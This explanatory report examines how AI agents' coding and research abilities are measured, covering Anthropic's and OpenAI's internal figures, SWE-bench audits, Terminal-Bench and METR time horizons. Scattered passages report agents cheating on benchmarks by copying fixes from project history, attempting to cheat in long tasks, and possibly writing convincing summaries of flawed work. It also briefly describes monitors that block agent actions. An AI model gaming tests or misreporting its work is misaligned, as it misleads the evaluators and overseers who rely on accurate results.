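Claude led 26% of this weighted total in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

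The way the index works could exaggerate the large increase from under 1% to 26%. A category adds nothing to the share that Claude leads until its rating reaches level 4, and then it adds its full weight. If many categories were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of work to that level at once. For the same reason, the near-zero figure for February doesn't mean that Claude was doing little then.

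It is also unclear how Anthropic produced the February figure, because the sample of tasks comes from July. If Anthropic applied the July categories to February, a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the increase. But Claude would then have had to reconstruct from old documents how people worked five months earlier, which is harder than describing how they work now.

A person still supervises the work that Claude leads, but the index doesn't measure how closely. The separate oversight figures in Anthropic's report mostly cover automatic checks for dangerous actions. In August, a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. These figures don't show whether anyone checked that the work was correct.

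### Why the two measures don't match

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents do more of its research.

| | OpenAI's success rate | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| The whole that the percentage refers to | Tasks of a given length that researchers gave to agents | AI research and development work, including work that people do themselves |
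| What counts towards it | The agent succeeded without an intervention | Claude does most of the work while a person supervises |
| How tasks enter the total | In separate groups by length | Weighted by human working time |
| Most recent figure | 46% and 35% in October 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

If a company gave agents only the simplest tenth of its work and they succeeded 95% of the time, its success rate would be far higher than OpenAI's, but its agents could lead no more than a tenth of the work. If agents at another company attempted nearly everything and needed a correction on most tasks, they could lead most of the work despite a low unaided success rate.

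The two measures can also classify the same work differently. In Anthropic's example of the broken data pipeline, Claude asked an engineer whether to deploy its repair. This is a clear case of leading, but it would be an unaided success under OpenAI's measure only if the engineer's answer didn't count as an intervention.

### Models as judges of real work

Both companies rely on models to judge the work, largely because there is far too much of it for people to read. Another reason is privacy, which is partly why Johnston and colleagues used an automated pipeline to study Codex use. They also identified eight-hour requests using a model's estimates of how long the work would take a person. In a January study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the tasks were and how successful it had been.

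Judges of this kind make mistakes that don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a classifier mislabels one success in ten as a failure and one failure in ten as a success. If the true success rate is 5%, the measured rate will be 14%, because there are many more failures than successes to mislabel. If the true rate is 45%, the measured rate will be 46%. Random errors like these make low success rates look better than they are and improvements look smaller.

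A lenient classifier would overstate the success rate. If it accepted one failure in five as a success and made no other mistakes, a reported rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 33%. The trend would also be wrong if the leniency changed over time. For example, newer models might write more convincing final messages about flawed work, and a classifier influenced by those messages would show progress where there was none. OpenAI describes success rates as complex to develop and validate, and its September report doesn't state how often the classifier agreed with human judges.

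The definition of success can affect the measured success rate more than the judge's errors do. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, the success rate for experts fell from about 80% to 15% when success required hard evidence. Many of the sessions without such evidence may well have succeeded.

The estimates of human working time are uncertain too. A researcher who knows the code might fix the crashing job in two hours, while a newcomer might need six. The classifier has to assign a single estimate, and if it tends to use the newcomer's time, researchers who know the code could finish OpenAI's "four-to-eight-hour tasks" faster than that label suggests.

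Models from the same family may miss the same errors, which is a concern when one judges another's work. Anthropic's index uses Claude to rate Claude, and OpenAI's classifier is presumably one of its own models. Anthropic does use separate models to investigate the work and to rate it, so the second can catch careless reasoning by the first. But if an agent fixes a memory crash in a way that quietly changes the experiment, a closely related judge might also accept the fix as reasonable.

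People or another company's model could check a random sample of the ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor these measurements, among other things. This would help most if the evaluators could choose the sessions themselves and see what happened to the work afterwards.

### Tasks with no clear outcome

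Sessions with uncertain outcomes could change the results more than any of these errors. Suppose the classifier can establish the outcome of 60 out of 100 sessions, and 28 of those 60 are successes. The published rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all the uncertain sessions were failures, to 68%, if they were all successes. OpenAI's September report doesn't give the share of sessions that were uncertain, so readers can't calculate this range for the real data.

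It also isn't obvious whether the published rate is too high or too low. Researchers who give up on an agent may close the session without leaving any trace of the failure, which would inflate the rate. But a researcher who gets a useful explanation of a strange result may also close the session and move on, and the rate would be too low if such successes weren't counted.

It seems clearer that the exclusion favours work that is easy to check. A repaired training job either runs or crashes, but advice about which experiment to do next might not prove right or wrong for months. The success rate therefore mainly reflects performance on the most easily checked parts of research. Benchmarks have the same limitation, although OpenAI's data probably include a lot of work that no benchmark author would have thought to test.

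### What real tasks add

Despite these problems, records of real use have some advantages that a benchmark can't easily match. The researchers wanted the work done, so nobody had to guess which tasks were realistic. The agents also had to work with the company's own code, half-finished experiments and vague instructions. And the answer to an unsolved research problem is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

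A compromise is to take tasks from real work but keep them fixed. Epoch AI did this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the models by the standards the organisation expects of people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt in February, an Epoch AI researcher found that AI failed all of his tasks.

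The 65% is an average score on a rubric, a list of things that good work should include, not the share of tasks the models finished. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unusable. Using fixed tasks avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks, but these tasks cover only what one small organisation does.

Agents also appear to do much worse on real work than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those from data on the same models' work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those from work inside Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

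That is probably a large part of it, but the two sides of the comparison are also measured differently. The benchmark-based lengths are extrapolations from METR's measurements. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would often be faster, so the same task can count as longer in METR's data. Nobody interrupts an agent during a benchmark, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in early to save time, and a task the agent might have finished alone then no longer counts as an unaided success. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 33, but they make the true gap hard to estimate.

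## How do benchmarks test agents on real software projects?

Most software benchmarks give an agent a problem that programmers have already solved and run automatic tests on the result. Every agent gets the same tasks, so the score can't rise just because people hand over easier work, as it could in OpenAI's records. But the tests have to be fair, and the answers have to stay out of the models' training data. Both have proved difficult for SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, and its successors.

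### How SWE-bench turns a repaired bug into a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that the people who run the project review before accepting. Many pull requests include new tests along with the fix, so they provide most of what a benchmark task needs.

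The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and turned some of them into tasks.

1. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.
2. They went back to the version of the project from before the fix.
3. They added the new tests and ran them, then applied the fix and ran them again.
4. They kept the task if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if the software installed and ran without errors.

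This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue and the old version of the project but never sees the tests. Its changes must pass both the tests that used to fail, which check the repair, and the tests that already passed, which check that the rest of the project still works. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour. The average task has 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmer's fix changed about 33 of them, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work.

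One of the tasks involves Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx did not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters" when a particular setting was on, and included the code that seemed to be at fault. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The programmer's fix checked the setting first. SWE-Llama's version failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off. Its change would probably have satisfied the user who reported the bug but broken the documentation of people who had the setting off.

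Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose some files from the project, and the model wrote its changes in one response without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. The later rise in scores therefore comes from both better models and putting them in a loop with tools.

### The Verified subset

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to give a warning in the exact words the programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

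*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them had a serious objection. They judged that 38.3% of the tasks had overly vague descriptions and that 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

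The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the checkers had removed impossible tasks.

The programmers estimated that 196 of the 500 remaining tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour, assuming the person doing the task could work out the solution.

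### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

Scores on Verified rose quickly at first, but the best score increased only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

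| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three problems and its tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

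OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Flaws in the other 362 tasks would more likely be tests that accept bad solutions. The 82 tasks found to be flawed make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could score above about 84%, but a table in R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a score of 95.5% as of June. At that score, Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks. A model can pass a flawed task by remembering the original fix or, sometimes, by guessing the hidden requirement.

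OpenAI found signs that models have memorized fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for that task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

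OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID, and Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

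This is strong evidence that the models saw some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model could recall, and a model may have been able to solve a task even without remembering it. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved so few tasks that the comparison is little help in judging the models of 2026.

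OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other companies to do the same, but Anthropic still reported them for its models in June. A score of 95.5% leaves little room to separate stronger models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and scores levelled off just below the maximum that those errors allow. Scores on Verified passed its apparent maximum, which is arguably a worse sign.

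### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it to have longer tasks and less contamination. The original fixes for its tasks change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files, and none changes fewer than 10 lines. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

The 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and form three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but some may have trained on it anyway. Another 858 tasks are kept secret so that researchers can later check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. The last 276 come from the private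 code of startups.

To make the tests fair, people added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names that the tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The additions probably keep the tests from rejecting many valid solutions, but they also make the tasks easier than real ones, since a real bug report seldom states exactly what the finished code should contain.

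GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks with a larger budget and 25.9% with a smaller one. It scored 15.7% on the startups' tasks. Contamination could explain some of the gap between 41.8% and 15.7%, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with, and those runs may have had the smaller budget.

OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark and didn't name another. The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular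 AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

A user of the forum LessWrong had warned about this the day after OpenAI made the recommendation, in a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The user agreed that Verified was faulty, but had also audited 100 random Pro tasks with help from Claude. The most common fault in the audit was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required the agent to reproduce a bug that was in the project's own code at the time.

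Tests that are too lenient raise scores and tests that are too strict lower them, so a count of broken tasks doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. The errors may also affect some models more than others. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, because some models had cheated on SWE-Bench Pro by copying the fix from the project's history. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8 and one point behind Claude Fable 5, both in Claude Code.

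### Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro test only changes to existing code. Terminal-Bench covers whole tasks on a command line, such as training a model, configuring a network or analysing data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. People write the tasks specifically for the benchmark, so the tests don't depend on how one programmer fixed a bug.

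*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues, however, that tasks written specifically for benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine work.

Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 with 80 tasks and has changed several times since. By version 2.1, most leading models scored between 75% and 84%. Version 3.0 had 74 harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% on them, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%. The new tasks separated the models much better. For example, the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

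Before accepting a task for Terminal-Bench 3.0, the organisers had experts review it and ran several agents on it, including one that tried to cheat. The benchmark runs its tests on a separate machine that the agent can't alter. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks. The latest models always solved two of them, models refused to attempt two, two had solutions online, and two had other defects. The new version also fixed 19 tasks and gave agents eight hours per task, because time limits that were too short had added noise to the scores.

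Such changes can affect a score even if the model stays the same. Fable 5 went from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% in OpenAI's results for version 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 34.4% to 37.3%. The two sets of results may have used different settings, but they are at least a reason not to compare scores across versions. The organisers now use version numbers to show whether a change requires new runs, rescoring of old runs, or neither.

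### Freelance jobs and longer projects

SWE-Lancer addresses a different weakness of most benchmarks, which count a trivial fix and a major feature equally. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, OpenAI collected more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. The most expensive job was worth $32,000. In the programming jobs, tests run the finished software from end to end, as a user would, and experienced engineers checked the tests three times. In the management jobs, the model chooses between proposals and is marked correct if it picks the one the original manager chose.

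Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, for notional earnings of $403,000 across both. No client paid the model anything. The model is now very old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests much longer work. It has 20 tasks in software engineering and related fields. Attempts use 27.2 million tokens on average, and one used 877 million. The agents available in June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. Because there are only 20 tasks, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

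Some companies also use private tasks to test how well agents make large changes to existing systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 63.9% on the company's own database migrations, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Private tasks are less likely to appear in training data, but outsiders can't inspect them for flaws like those in SWE-bench.

### How the scaffold and budget change a score

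The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three OpenAI models on the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, once in Codex and once in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the scores that OpenAI had reported.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
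| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model, nano, scored higher in Codex than the largest did in Terminus-2. This looks quite different from Liu and Han's finding that changing the scaffold usually made no more difference than rerunning the same one. OpenAI may have trained its models to work with Codex's tools, which would give Codex an unusual advantage. The effect of switching scaffolds was also much larger for the two small models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points higher in Terminus-2 than Anthropic had reported.

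The budget can matter just as much. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same 731 tasks in a single scaffold, SWE-Agent. It scored 25.9% with a limit of $2 per task and 41.8% in their main results, without that limit. Under the $2 limit, 73% of its failed attempts ended before it submitted any solution. Testing with such a limit is reasonable, but it measures whether an agent can solve a task cheaply rather than whether it can solve it at all.

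Using more tokens doesn't always improve an agent's results. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* notes that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher effort settings use far more tokens without a proportional gain in the success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its run, while the stronger Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

The number of agents can also affect a score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. The largest scaffold effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between steps. The higher score also took less money and a lower effort setting. Neither test involves ordinary programming,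 so the effects on software tasks could be smaller.

### How much a score could vary by chance

Even with a fixed model, scaffold and budget, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the agent's success rate on all tasks of that type could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

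Running every task several times reduces only part of this uncertainty, because it shows how consistent the agent is on those 100 tasks but not how it would do on others. The margins of error on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard reflect the variation between runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty about an agent's general ability.

The formula is also valid only if tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project tend to be easy or hard together. Deng and colleagues found that every model scored below 10% on some projects, while some models scored above 50% on others. The 731 public tasks come from only 11 projects, about 66 per project. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, the tasks would provide as much information about other projects as roughly 97 independent tasks (731/(1 + 65 × 0.1)). At a score of 80%, the margin would grow from 3 points to 8.

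Comparing two agents on the same tasks can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose one agent solves 64 of 100 tasks and the other solves 56. If the first solved every task the second did, plus eight more, two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. But if the first alone solved 24 tasks and the second alone solved 16, equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task to tell them apart.

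### The latest scores

The margins in this table use the simple formula and treat the tasks as independent. R&D World compiled the scores for Verified and SWE-Bench Pro from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | High score | Model | Date | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | ±2 points |
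| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | ±3 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ±8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ±12 points |

OpenAI ran Astra in its research environment or through its API, and its table doesn't name a scaffold for each score. The table shows the best result across effort settings, which probably makes the scores slightly too high, because the best of several noisy results is likely to include some luck.

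On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20 points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, a difference of between one and two tasks. On DeepSWE, four models score between 72.7% and 74.1% in OpenAI's table, and Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, notes that Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week. These results show a clear gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but they can't establish which model is best at programming.

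Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes coding improvements in newer models and says they helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

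## How long a task can an agent complete?

The strongest public agents can finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to measurements METR published in November 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Because task length is measured in human working time, researchers can use the time horizon to compare models that would score near 0% and near 100% on the same benchmark.

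Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time-horizon measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But what counts as a "week"-long time horizon depends on which people were timed, which tasks they did and what curve METR fitted to the results.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

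The steps below follow *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the paper that introduced the measure.

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ranged from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster.
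2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.
3. The agent attempts each task about eight times (six in later measurements). If a task produces a numerical score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.
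4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which later made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unusable.
5. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

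If an agent has a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its predicted success rate on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. The exponent is −1.2 because one hour is two doublings shorter than four hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, and ln 4 divided by 0.6 is 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon of four hours, or about 48 minutes. A user who wants the agent to succeed four times out of five therefore has to give it tasks about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

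The slope in this example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on LessWrong, METR's first measurement of GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.56.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In the example it would be just over a minute, so measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

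### What the number doesn't mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it, not by how long an agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one attempt, while a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. An agent with a four-hour horizon might run all night and fail at a task that takes a person four hours, or it might finish the task in 40 minutes.

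An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it will complete every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5's average success rate on tasks near its original horizon was roughly half, but on about two-thirds of those tasks it either succeeded every time or failed every time. Retrying doesn't help with a task the agent always fails, and a user can't identify those tasks by their length.

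The horizon also applies only to work like the test tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons were different. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Doubling times and revisions

The original paper, from March 2025, reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The updated version by Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, and estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

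In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to METR's set, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the tasks were easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Of the 228, 157 come from HCAST, METR's main collection, and another 66 take under a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The other five are from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

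The revision left the long-run doubling time almost unchanged but made recent progress look faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The comparison in the first row is the weakest, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both columns. The differences between the rows matter more for forecasts. A horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

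Individual models' horizons changed more than the trend did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a November 2023 GPT-4 model fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It also switched testing software, which had a smaller effect.

METR then added newer models as they came out, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a step that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. For the first three models, the table gives the January estimates, which predate that correction. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

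| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 | 8.5–55 |

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

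### Too few long tasks

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If an agent solved three of the five, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The confidence intervals show the same problem. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and fitting the curve to each sample. For a strong agent, some samples contain hardly any failures, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest tasks. This is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the original set.

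The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Those results are impressive whatever the exact time horizon is.

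A LessWrong post from April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that such wide intervals would keep METR from showing that a new model was better than Opus 4.6. A METR staff member replied, agreeing that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem and saying that METR was working on it. But the staff member also pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the better model will still have the longer one. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

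The post also suggested testing models in Claude Code and Codex, in case METR's own scaffolds limited their performance. METR had tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference.

METR released new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

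That rate fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and an increase from 12 to 40 hours is 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months. Press coverage of the update gave it as four, which is close to the January revision's rate for models since 2023.

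### Whose working time?

The people METR times are new to the project and have about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues tested how much unfamiliarity with the code matters, using a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the problems as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

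A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job. The gap may be smaller for a week-long task, because a newcomer would learn the project along the way. But an agent's horizon would probably be well below the published figure if it were measured against a laboratory's own staff.

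On the other hand, METR's method can make the horizon too short, because it averages only the successful attempts. In the original paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR would record two hours, though most people need longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much such problems matter. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

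If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double too, and the trend would have the same slope. A bias would change the slope only if it grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such a bias by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Tidy tasks with automatic scoring

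METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

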